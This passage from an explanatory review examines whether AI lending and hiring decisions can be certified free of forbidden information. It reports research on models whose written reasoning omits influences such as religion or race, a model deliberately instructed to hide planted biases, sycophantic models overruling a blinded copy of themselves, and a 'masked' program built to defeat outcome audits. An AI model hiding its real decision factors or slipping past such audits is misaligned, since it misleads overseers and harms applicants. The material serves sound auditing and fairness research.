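A single pair proves little. The models' wording was partly random and they answered each version only once, so some decisions would have changed anyway. The evidence for influence is that, across many pairs, decisions changed more often in one direction than the other. The size of an effect is still uncertain. For religion, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points. All 52 effects passed the paired test, but only 35 of the 52 intervals exclude zero, probably because the interval formula treats the two versions as separate samples, which makes the intervals too wide.

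Some edits also changed more than the trait being tested. In a published comparison of formal and casual applications for a holiday loan, the formal excerpt mentions the applicant's family and the casual one does not. The religion and pronoun edits were narrower, so they are better evidence.

The researchers found that QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning, cited no larger a share of its influences than an ordinary model built on the same base. Of the concepts that significantly affected the reasoning model's loan decisions, 97.0% failed the silence condition because the model cited them too often. For the ordinary model, the figure was 97.2%. Each model had three unverbalized biases. Both models therefore disclosed most of the influences that the test detected, but an exclusion claim fails if even one forbidden influence goes unmentioned.

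### What an empty cell means

The main tables give an effect size wherever a model had an unverbalized bias. Most of the other cells contain "n.s.", which can mean either that the researchers tested the concept and its effect did not reach significance, or that nobody had proposed the concept for testing. In the second case there is no evidence about whether the model used the concept, so a bank cannot treat a cell without an effect size as a certificate that it did not.

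The other label, "verb.", means that the model cited the concept too often to meet the silence condition. In some cases, the concept had a significant effect and the reasoning disclosed it. In others, the model cited the concept so often when it read the original files that the researchers filtered it out before measuring its effect. Across the six models' runs, this filter removed 47% of the concepts without a reported effect. Grok 4.1 Fast has no unverbalized biases in the admissions task largely because it mentions demographic factors so often, so this result does not show that race had no effect. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

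The search may have missed biases even for concepts that the researchers tested. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, an effect had to be about 4 to 5 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test could easily miss an effect of 3 points, which would change about 30 decisions in every 1,000. In five runs of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, the researchers found a preference for minority ethnicity only twice. They also planted 40 secret biases in another model by instructing it to favour certain applicants and hide the reason. The search found 34. It missed the other six because the model that judged the reasoning wrongly concluded that the reasoning cited the concept.

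These strict thresholds suit a study meant to avoid false accusations. A certificate instead needs an upper limit on how large an undetected effect could be. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) moves toward this by recommending that audits of medical models report their noise floor (how much answers vary when nothing relevant has changed) and the smallest effect they could have detected. A hospital could then state that any average effect of sex was probably smaller than a given figure.

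An upper limit on the average effect would still not limit the effect on individual decisions. If religion changed equal numbers of a model's decisions in each direction, b and c would be equal and the model would pass McNemar's test, as the coin rule does.

### A preference that survived a swap

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that can detect changes in both directions, because it examines each question separately and samples many answers to it. In an introductory example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations in either version mentioned gender. One explanation in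 the first version relied on the younger candidate's problem-solving skills, while one in the second relied on the older candidate's experience.

To generalise the example, they compare two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal effect is the average distance between the model's answers to the original question and its answers to edited versions:

causal effect = average of D(answers to edited question ‖ answers to original question)

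Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of answers have the same probabilities. The other number is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts.

That score helps compare explanations, but it can be high even when an exclusion claim is false. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored a fairly high 0.72 for faithfulness, although the men's wealth had a causal effect of 0.28 and the model's explanations cited wealth only 2% of the time. The score was high mainly because the explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a larger effect.

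GPT-4o almost always declined to choose between the men, citing the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning a social group had apparently made the model more cautious. This caution may be desirable, but it would still have been false to say that wealth played no part. The study used only 30 questions for each of its two tasks, so it is better evidence that explanations can leave out influences than of how often they do.

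### Checks on newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. The direction of these preferences matches what Arcuschin and colleagues found. However, the models answered with one word and no reasoning, so the study does not test whether they would have disclosed the influence.

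GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. Its race result does not show that the model ignored names, because an average can hide differences within individual pairs. The researchers report that every model released since 2024 gave different answers to the two candidates in at least 547 pairs, about 2% of the total. For GPT-5.4-mini, the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. Some of these changes may have been noise, since the models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt.

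The audit of pain management likewise tested short structured answers, and found no racial or sex disparities in four open-weight models that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the researchers wrote only six cases. They propose testing free-text answers next, in case the short format prevents disparities.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) examined written reasoning in five open models on four tests of gender stereotypes. Asking a model to think step by step did not reliably reduce its bias. Mistral-7B improved on one test, where the rate at which it correctly answered that it could not tell rose from 64% to 95%. On another, QwQ's preference for stereotyped over anti-stereotyped answers rose from 0.35 to 0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some chains of thought were logically correct and still ended in a biased answer, so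 checking the logic would not have been enough to detect the bias.

### Removing the question before the answer

A designer can make written reasoning a real bottleneck by taking the file away before the model answers. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) train models this way in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. The model reads a question and writes a chain of thought of limited length, 50 to 150 tokens (words or parts of words) depending on the task. The researchers then remove the question, and the same model predicts the answer from the chain alone. They call this Markovian because, as in a Markov process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the chain of thought.

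During training, the model earns a reward for writing text that makes the correct answer more probable:

reward = ln P(correct answer | text) − ln P₀(correct answer | text₀)

P₀ and text₀ come from an untrained copy of the model, so the reward measures improvement over that copy. A separate penalty discourages text that the untrained copy would be unlikely to write about the same question. The penalty is meant to keep the text in ordinary language and prevent a secret code.

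The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers measured reliance on the text by deleting words, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. The last column shows how much more accuracy the model lost from this damage than a model that could still see the question.

| Task | Before training | Trained, question removed | Trained, question visible | Extra loss when the text is damaged |
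|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 points |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 points |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 points |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 points |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 points |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 8.9 points |

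Removing the question therefore lowered accuracy by fewer than four points on average, but by 13 points on the exam questions. Addition was the exception in the damage test because every digit in the working matters. Replacing 20% of the characters made about half the correct answers wrong, whether or not the model could see the question.

Unsurprisingly, damaging the text hurts performance more when the model has nothing else to read. The damage tests also do not establish which parts of the text matter. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mostly copies any answer stated there and relies less on the intermediate steps. If so, damage would matter mainly when it changed a phrase such as "the answer is 42". An exclusion claim does not need the damage tests, because an engineer can check directly that the program removes the question.

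The restriction does not limit what information the model uses while it is writing. Viteri and colleagues do not claim full faithfulness, and they acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a chain of reasoning to fit. They consider this unlikely in practice, partly because a model cannot solve a hard problem in the brief computation it performs while reading. That argument is reasonable for adding 15 numbers but weaker for a loan application, which may require no long calculation. None of their tasks involved judging applicants.

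### When the classifier can still see the picture

The standard image classifier in *Explanation Bottleneck Models* is a loose bottleneck because it sees image features as well as the caption. To test how much it depended on the caption, the researchers replaced the caption with random words. Accuracy on bird photographs fell from 80.99% to 44.42%, which they take as evidence that the captions matter. But random words contain no information about the bird, and guessing among 200 species would be right only 0.5% of the time. The classifier must have got the rest of its accuracy from the image features, so if a caption omits something, that is no evidence that the classifier did not use it.

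When BLIP, a fairly small model, wrote the explanations, switching to the strict version cut accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, from 67.83% to 18.26%. When the larger LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna wrote them, accuracy was 73.73% from captions alone and 74.42% with image features added. The strict design therefore loses little accuracy when the explanation writer is good enough, and a company that needs an exclusion claim has little reason to choose the loose one.

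Better captions can also contain more forbidden information. Accuracy was 64.01% when an earlier LLaVA model wrote the captions without further training, and 71.41% when it was trained together with the strict classifier. The researchers attribute the gain to captions that describe the relevant details more fully. Some of it may instead have come from wording that only the classifier had learned to interpret, and accuracy alone is not enough to rule this out.

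### How framing gets through a strict bottleneck

Suppose the bank adopts the strict design for loans. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the file and writes an assessment, a program checks that the assessment does not mention religion, and a separate predictor decides from the assessment alone. Religion could still affect the decision. If Claude calls a debt ratio "an insurmountable concern" for an applicant of one religion and "outweighed by strong credit" for an applicant of another, a predictor that responds sensibly to the words will reject the first and approve the second.

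This leakage is hard to see because each assessment is plausible on its own, and framing that carries only about a thousandth of a bit of information about religion can reproduce the whole 3.7-point gap.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, observed leakage of this kind in résumé summaries. Four language models each summarised about 1,000 artificial résumés for matching jobs, with each résumé appearing under eight names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. Each summary was to give facts from the résumé in three sentences and assess how well the applicant suited the job in a fourth. The instructions forbade mentioning sensitive attributes and required neutral wording, such as "they" for the applicant. The models largely complied. Among nearly a million summaries, 99.6% omitted the first name, and none contained the surname or a gendered pronoun.

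The wording still depended slightly on the name. The researchers measured chance variation by generating repeated summaries under the same name, and found that summaries under different names shared fewer words than chance would explain. The facts stayed largely the same, and average positivity differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The changes were mostly in the assessments and were concentrated in a minority of extreme cases.

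When another language model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the differences in framing made those decisions less stable but did not consistently favour one group. A name might help an applicant with one résumé and hurt an applicant with another, so an audit of average outcomes could miss the harm to applicants who lose interviews because of their names.

The safeguards in Markovian training do not solve this problem. Viteri and colleagues found that chains written by their trained Llama model also helped Mistral, Phi and the much older GPT-2 predict the answers. This is good evidence against a private code, because GPT-2 should not be able to read a sophisticated one. But "an insurmountable concern" is ordinary English that any model can interpret. The penalty for unusual text does not help either, because it compares the text with what the untrained copy would write given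 the same file, which includes religion. If the untrained copy already frames debts differently by religion, the penalty encourages the trained model to keep doing so.

### Which exclusion claims survive

A claim that a decision did not use some information is best supported when the explanation writer never saw that information. If the bank deletes a sentence about religion before the writer sees it, the sentence cannot affect the explanation's framing. The same reasoning supports letting a model consult a copy of itself that has not seen the information. If the bank withholds a document, it must also make sure that the model cannot find it with a search tool and did not learn its contents in training.

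Certifying that a model did not use forbidden information covers only the information removed from its input. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés without explicit demographic fields. The résumés differed in sociocultural cues but listed the same languages. The models still recovered the applicant's background from the remaining prose at an overall rate of 0.757. An employer who redacts names and nationalities can truthfully certify that the model did not read those fields, but not that it did not infer the applicant's ethnicity from the rest of the résumé.

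An applicant's religion may affect how an assessment is framed even if the assessment never mentions it. The bank therefore cannot use that omission to support the claim an applicant is most likely to hear, that religion played no part. Even with a strict bottleneck, the bank can certify only that the predictor never received the word "religion". Searching for related words does not solve the problem, since "debt ratio" is a legitimate term whether or not religion influenced the framing.

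If a bank cannot redact the file, it could rerun the writer with the religion changed, but the free text will seldom match word for word. Nghiem and colleagues ran every version twice because a language model's wording can vary even under settings meant to prevent it. When the wording changes, the bank has to compare many reruns to separate the effect of religion from noise, so it is again estimating an average with a margin of error.

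The bank could also forbid assessments and let the writer report only facts. The résumé study suggests that this would remove much, but not all, of the name's influence. Most of the variation was in the assessments, but the third sentence, which was supposed to be factual, also varied more with the name than the first did. A writer could still favour an applicant by choosing which facts to report. A form with the same numerical fields for every applicant would remove that choice, leaving only the risk that the writer fills in some fields less accurately for one group than for another.

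## Language models that consult a blinded copy of themselves

If a language model has already read the woman's whole file, the bank can tell it to ignore her race and sex, or have it send a redacted version to a fresh copy of itself and use the copy's answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared these approaches using GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

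The experiment used 65 scenarios that each require a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. "Yes" is always the better outcome for that person. Combining two genders with four racial or ethnic groups gave 520 versions. Another 65 versions mention neither race nor gender and call the person "they", and the answers to these are the blinded baseline.

The versions of each scenario are identical except for race, gender and the grammar that depends on them. In the Anthropic dataset that Christian and Mazor adapted, by contrast, 91% of the sets of prompts that should have differed only in race also differed in other ways. One scenario described a 60-year-old military recruit as "old" when the recruit was a white man and "young" when the recruit was a Black woman.

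The researchers measured each answer in log-odds:

response = ln [P(yes) / P(no)]

A response of 0 means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. GPT-4.1's responses to the full scenarios differed from its blinded responses by 3.85 on average, enough to raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 98%. The same shift would matter much less if the probability were already 99.9%, so the average does not show how many decisions changed. Both models favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women, much as other models did in the paired tests of hiring and loan decisions.

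### Instructions that moved the answers further away

Christian and Mazor then tried several ways of asking the models to disregard race and gender. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer.

| What the researchers did | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the full scenario with no special instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Told the model not to discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
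| Told it to ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Asked what it would have decided if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Added a redacted version and told it to consider only that | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded baseline. Suppose a model's blinded response is 0, and with the full scenario it gives 1.5 for a Black applicant and 0.5 for a white one. The gap between the groups is 1, and so is the average distance from the blinded answer. If an instruction changes the responses to 5.1 and 4.9, the gap shrinks to 0.2 but the distance grows to 5. Qwen's answers shifted in this general way, with "yes" becoming more likely under each of the first three instructions.

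Differences can also cancel out across scenarios. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 without special instructions. When asked what it would have decided without knowing race or gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95.

The right measure depends on the claim. If every racial label moved the answer by the same amount, switching labels would not change the answer, and the model would pass the direct-effect test. But the claim that the model decided as if it had never seen the label would still be false. A withheld document has no alternative value to switch to, so the natural test is the distance from the blinded answer. Part of that distance may come from the wording of the instruction rather than from knowledge of race or gender.

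The last row of the table shows that giving the model a correctly redacted scenario is not enough if it can still read the original. The researchers asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, inserted a correct rewrite as if the model had produced it, and asked for a decision based on the rewrite alone. Race and gender no longer had a statistically significant average effect, but GPT-4.1 was now too inclined to say "yes" and Qwen too inclined to say "no". Poor redaction cannot explain this, because the rewrite was correct, but the full scenario was still present earlier in the conversation.

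An older experiment supports the same conclusion. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, asked Llama-2-70B-chat trivia questions that included the user's opinion, such as a wrong guess at the answer. The model answered 62.8% correctly, and 71.7% when instructed to answer in an unbiased way. When it first rewrote the prompt without the opinion and then answered from the rewrite alone, it got 80.3% right, close to the 82.0% it got when the original prompt contained no opinion. But accuracy was only 74.5% when the model could see the original prompt as well as the rewrite.

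### Knowledge that a fresh copy would share

Some newer models also fail to ignore what they know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.1, to forecast events using only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction should have made forecasts of events the models had met in training no better than forecasts of events that happened after training, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. The reasoning models referred to facts from 2023 or later in barely 1% of their written reasoning, yet their forecasts benefited more from forbidden knowledge than those of the other models.

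A comparison between two models makes it unlikely that the later events were simply harder to predict. DeepSeek-V3.2 had training data from late 2024 and GPT-5.1 did not. On questions about that period, DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events too recent to be in either model's training data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found a similar mismatch between what models said and what they did. They told models to play people who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. When asked directly, two of the models never claimed to recognise a real item in 96 questions each. But five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than invented items with similar names. The invented names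 may have been slightly less appealing, so hidden knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

Models can sometimes pretend successfully not to know something. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model playing a character would use speech that the character could not hear or understand. Most of the open-weight models did so in most of their replies, while most of the proprietary ones did not. For some models, though, success depended on incidental details such as how the prompt described the character, so a bank could hardly certify that a decision did not use forbidden information by having the model pretend not to know it.

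A blinded copy would not have solved the forecasting problem, because the forbidden knowledge came from training and every copy has the same training. Blinding can remove only information in the prompt, such as the race listed in an applicant's file.

### Asking the copy

Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, with no memory of the conversation, and returns the copy's reply. In one case, GPT-4.1 had to estimate what it would have decided about a photographer's submission without knowing the photographer's race or gender. It sent the copy only the other details. Because the copy receives nothing but the prompt, information left out of the prompt cannot affect its reply, even if that information would have biased it.

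The models often didn't use the tool, and when they did, their redactions were imperfect. The last three columns of the table give shares of the prompts the models sent to their copies.

| Model and instruction | Consulted the copy | Stated race | Stated gender | Used gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ignore race and gender | 24% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1, if you didn't know | 35% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
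| Qwen2.5-7B, ignore race and gender | 30% | 8% | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, if you didn't know | 8% | 7% | 10% | 65% |

The models almost never consulted the copy when the researchers only told them not to discriminate. Sometimes the prompt a model wrote for the copy also left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. A simple program could catch most of these errors by rejecting any prompt that contains "he" or "she" or lacks a question. It could also require the model to consult the copy.

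### What a clean redaction can still reveal

Proxies are harder to catch. The scenarios contained few of them, because the researchers had written race and gender into fixed templates, but real files are full of names, addresses and personal histories. California prosecutors have faced this problem since January 2025, when the state began requiring them to make a first charging decision from redacted police reports. The California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024) require prosecutors' offices to remove stated race, names and skin colour, but let each office decide whether to remove indirect clues. Chohlas-Wood, discussing a redaction system that removes names and locations, told Law360 that these are two of the biggest proxies for race.

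Even a perfect redaction under the state's rules may leave enough for a prosecutor to infer race, according to *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026). The paper uses language models to look for the remaining clues, and notes that the models may be better than people at inferring race from text. That ability would help in an audit, but it could also let a blinded copy pick up clues that a human checker misses.

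The first model can also add information to the redacted prompt, since it reads everything before writing it. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might happen, using a system that detects illicit Bitcoin transactions. The language model that judged each transaction was not shown its risk score, and changing the score left all 600 of the model's replies identical, so the score had no direct effect on the judge. But another AI agent had seen the score while gathering the evidence, and the form of that evidence partly revealed it. Given one high-scoring and one low-scoring transaction, a classifier could tell which was which about 80% of the time, from clues such as how many wallets the agent had looked up and how many errors its tools had returned.

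Chaughule and colleagues attribute this to the agent having seen the score. Some of the connection might have existed anyway, because the score depends on the transaction. Still, the result is a good reason to have the redacting done by a separate program or by a model that never learns the forbidden information.

### When the first model has the last word

In Christian and Mazor's design, the copy only advises. The first model reads the copy's answer and then gives its own. Let q be the chance that the copy says "yes", u the chance that the first model says "yes" after a "yes" from the copy, and v the chance that it says "yes" after a "no". Then

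P(final yes) = q × u + (1 − q) × v

Redaction protects only q, because the other two numbers come from a model that has access to the applicant's race. If the copy always outputs "no" and the first model overrides it for 5% of one group and 15% of another, the approval rates differ by 10 percentage points even though the copy has no information about race.

To measure how often the models deferred to the copy, Christian and Mazor supplied correct redactions themselves. In the race and gender scenarios, both models followed the copy in the great majority of cases, though the paper gives no exact rate. Their answers were closer to the blinded baseline than with any of the instructions alone, and neither model significantly favoured any group.

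The models deferred less reliably in a second experiment, which tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. It used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates about washing up, and always presented both sides' accounts in full, changing only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side". When a position was the user's own, support for it rose by an average of 9.34 in log-odds for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user, by 5.94.

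The researchers blinded the copy by replacing the labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 followed the copy 79% of the time overall, 83% when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it did not. Qwen's two rates were 94% and 89%, but its reported overall rate of 85% is lower than both, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or calculated differently. The difference between the two rates was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of model and instruction. Sycophancy fell sharply but remained statistically significant in all six.

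Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had seen an unbiased answer and overruled it. This may read too much into the pattern. A model that kept its original bias and treated the copy's answer as strong but not decisive evidence would also defer more often when the copy agreed with the user. The distinction doesn't matter for an exclusion claim, because the final answer still depended on which side was the user's, even after the model consulted its blinded copy.

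### What a binding answer could certify

The bank could remove this gap by making the copy's answer final. Christian and Mazor suggest something similar, where the system redacts the conversation and the model continues from the redacted version. The redacted prompt would then be the explanation in an explanation bottleneck. The first model would write it, and the copy would be the predictor. The bank could certify that this version of the model computed the decision from this prompt alone, and that the prompt did not state the applicant's race or sex.

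Whether the certificate covers the whole system depends on how the blinded copy's prompt is produced. If a fixed program deletes the same fields, including race, from every file, an applicant's race entry has no direct effect on the decision. If a model that has read the entry writes the prompt, a checker has to rerun the redaction with a different race entry. Identical prompts then show that the entry had no direct effect for that file only. Neither version of the certificate rules out the use of proxies for race.

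To check the claim, an auditor would need a record of:

- the original file and the method of redaction, including any instructions to the model that carried it out;
- everything the copy received, including hidden instructions, stored memories and the results of any searches;
- the exact model version and settings;
- every call to a copy and every reply, with the final decision.

The list has to include every call because a model allowed to ask repeatedly could send several redactions and report only the reply that matches its own view. Rerunning the copy may not settle a dispute. Christian and Mazor found that GPT-4.1's probabilities varied substantially between identical calls, even with settings meant to prevent this, and averaged 50 calls for each result. In a close case, the auditor might get "yes" where the bank had recorded "no". The original reply therefore needs protection against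 later changes, for example through the cryptographic commitments described earlier.

If the bank lets the first model overrule the copy, it also needs a record of each override. California's rules for prosecutors are an example. Staff who are not involved in charging the case redact the report, and a prosecutor who does not know the redacted facts records whether the case should be charged. The same prosecutor then reads the full file and may change the decision, but must document and explain the change. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging* (2026), a proposed decision on who should pay for the programme, lists these duties as mandatory. Counties must also collect data on the changes, including the suspects' race, so researchers can compare how often prosecutors change the blind decision for suspects of each race.

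## Program analysis: proving an input unused and finding proxies inside a model

An auditor who can examine the model itself may not need an explanation. A trained model is a program, and computer scientists have methods for proving what a program does on every possible input without running it on each one. Some of these methods prove that a model does not use an input, and others search inside the model for proxies.

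### Proving that a network ignores an input

Urban and colleagues certify that a neural network passes the direct-effect test for chosen inputs, whatever else is in the applicant's file. Deleting those inputs would often be simpler, but a lender may have good reason to use age for some applicants and not others. An auditor can also test a suspected proxy, such as zip code, without the lender having to retrain the network.

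Their method is a form of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole ranges of values at once. They illustrate it on a tiny credit network with two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Four hidden nodes connect the inputs to the answer. Each node computes a weighted sum. If the sum is positive, the node is on and passes the sum along; otherwise the node is off and passes along zero. Once an analyst knows which nodes are on, the network reduces to linear formulas.

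In principle, the analyst can work backwards from each answer. Suppose the network refuses applicants over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. The analyst lists the combinations of amount and age that lead to refusal and those that lead to approval, then deletes age from both lists. Amounts above 10,000 now appear on both lists, so the decision depends on age for those amounts. This gets harder as the network grows, because four nodes have 16 on-off patterns and each extra node doubles the number.

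Urban and colleagues therefore begin with a cheaper forward pass, which finds nodes that stay on or off throughout a range. They set a budget of at most two unsettled nodes per range, and no range of amounts narrower than a quarter of the scale. In the example:

1. Over the full range of amounts, no node is settled, so the analysis splits the range in half.
2. In the lower half, three nodes are always on, which is within the budget.
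3. In the upper half, none is settled, so the analysis splits it again. Two nodes are always on for amounts from 0.5 to 0.75, but too few are settled above 0.75. That range is already as narrow as the budget allows, so the analysis sets it aside.
4. The backward analysis then examines amounts up to 0.75. It finds that age can change the decision between 0.54 and 0.75, and proves that it cannot below 0.54.

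The analysis certifies 54% of the input space, finds age dependence in 21%, and leaves the remaining 25% undecided. With a larger budget, the auditor could analyze that 25% further.

An analysis that calculates with ranges will never certify a network that uses age, but it may be too imprecise to certify one that ignores age. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the range calculation puts a network's output between −1.8 and 1, although its true minimum is −0.6. The calculation assumes that two hidden nodes can reach their maximum together, which no input allows.

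### How large a network the proofs can cover

Urban and colleagues tested networks trained on United States census data, with gender as the sensitive input and a time limit of 13 hours. The table shows the largest share of the input space that the analysis completed for each network.

| Hidden nodes | Share of input space analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 56 minutes |
| 12 | 99.1% | 1 hour 14 minutes |
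| 20 | 89.3% | Over 13 hours |
| 40 | 37.2% | 11 hours 32 minutes |
| 45 | 49.6% | 3 hours 23 minutes |

The analysis can handle larger networks when it is limited to a smaller part of the input space. For a network with 320 hidden nodes, an analysis limited to a twelfth of the space covered 88% of that part in just over an hour and a half.

They also trained networks on German credit data altered so that age made no difference to anyone's rating. For requests above €1,000, age could still change the answer in a typical 6.7% of the input space. When they added deliberate discrimination against people aged 60 and over, the figure rose to 23.4%. A bank therefore can't certify that its network ignores age by showing that age made no difference in the training data.

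These percentages are shares of possible files, not of actual applicants, because Urban and colleagues by default count every combination of inputs as equally likely. A region covering 1% of the input space could therefore contain half of a bank's customers. Their tool can also weight regions by how common they are, and a certificate that covers only part of the input space should use that weighting.

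Later verifiers have improved on this, though the networks remain small. Fairify, a tool from 2023, encodes the whole network as a logic problem and searches for two people who differ only in the protected attribute but receive different answers. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *FairQuant* that Fairify could certify only networks of up to about 100 neurons. Their own tool often finished in seconds where Fairify timed out after 30 minutes. FairQuant passes men and women through the network as two separate ranges, compares the answers, and splits the input space wherever the comparison is inconclusive. If it cannot certify every input, it reports the minimum percentage of inputs guaranteed to be treated fairly.

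Standard robustness tools prove that small changes to one particular input don't change a network's answer, but an exclusion claim covers all inputs, as *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) also points out. Kim and colleagues explain that applying such a tool to the whole input space doesn't solve this problem, because it would have to prove that everybody gets the same answer, which is false for any useful model.

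Engineers can also try to train or repair a network so that it has the property. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports that ordinary training on law school data produced a classifier that violated individual fairness in more than 74% of cases. The paper's method instead starts training from networks that Fairify has already verified for the entire input space. Ma and colleagues repair networks after training, and their guarantee covers a chosen set of files and every variation of those files in the protected attribute. Across the whole input space, the repair removed about 93% of the unfairness, compared with 73% for the best earlier method, but this result was measured, not proved. A bank could therefore use the repair to certify its decisions on a list of past applicants, but not its decisions on new ones.

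None of this work covers the language models discussed earlier. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) identifies the rapid growth in the number of paths through a network as the main obstacle to broader verification. It leaves larger networks and Transformers, the architecture used in most language models, to future work.

### Finding a proxy inside the program

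A network can ignore gender completely and still infer it from other inputs. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, look for such inferences among a program's intermediate steps. Their examples follow the case of Target, an American department store that drew criticism in 2012 for predicting customers' pregnancies from their purchases and marketing baby products to them. They compare four versions of such a program:

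- **Explicit use.** The retailer takes pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription data and advertises baby products to pregnant customers.
- **Inferred use.** It advertises to customers who have bought two products associated with pregnancy, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion.
- **No use.** It selects customers by a mixture of products, some associated with pregnancy and others, such as alcohol, with its absence. The selection as a whole is unrelated to pregnancy.
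- **Masked use.** It infers pregnancy from purchases, but also sends the adverts to some customers who are not pregnant and who rarely look at adverts.

The masked program is designed to defeat an audit of outcomes. Suppose that half of all customers look at adverts, whether or not they are pregnant. The retailer could send adverts to pregnant customers who look at them and to other customers who don't. Half of the pregnant customers and half of the others would then receive adverts, so receiving one would be independent of pregnancy, yet everyone who saw one would be pregnant. This is the coin rule with attention to adverts in place of the coin. A test that reverses the pregnancy entry would not expose the program either, because the program has no such entry.

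Datta and colleagues expose it by splitting the program into a step and everything that happens afterwards. Here the step is the check for vitamins and lotion. They measure how closely the step's result X matches the protected attribute Z by

strength = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is uncertainty in bits, as in the definition of mutual information. The strength is 1 if each determines the other, and 0 if they are independent. To measure influence, they replace the step's result for one customer with its result for another customer chosen at random, keep everything else the same, and calculate the probability that the output changes. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some step has a strength of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

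If half the customers are pregnant and the purchases identify them perfectly, the step in the masked program has a strength of 1. Its influence is 0.5, because a randomly chosen customer has a different pregnancy status half the time, and the output then always changes. Both of the bank's earlier rules also meet the definition. In the coin rule, the group entry has a strength of 1 and an influence of 0.5. In the neighbourhood rule, neighbourhood has the same influence but a strength of about 0.36, although it matches the group 90% of the time. An auditor who chose 0.5 as a moderate threshold for strength (ε) would miss this proxy.

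The measure counts uncertainty in both directions because almost any detailed set of inputs would count as a proxy if prediction in one direction were enough. For example, a customer's complete purchase history may reveal whether she is pregnant, but knowing that she is pregnant does not reveal the complete history. The two-way measure therefore gives the whole history a low score and the part of the program that picks out pregnancy a high score.

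### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

It would be convenient to define proxy use by a program's inputs and outputs alone, so that two programs which always give the same answers get the same verdict. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can meet four reasonable conditions:

1. If the attribute is an input and can change the output, the program uses it.
2. Replacing an input with a calculation that always gives the same value does not remove the use.
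3. Adding or removing an input that has no effect makes no difference.
4. If all the inputs together are independent of the attribute, the program does not use it.

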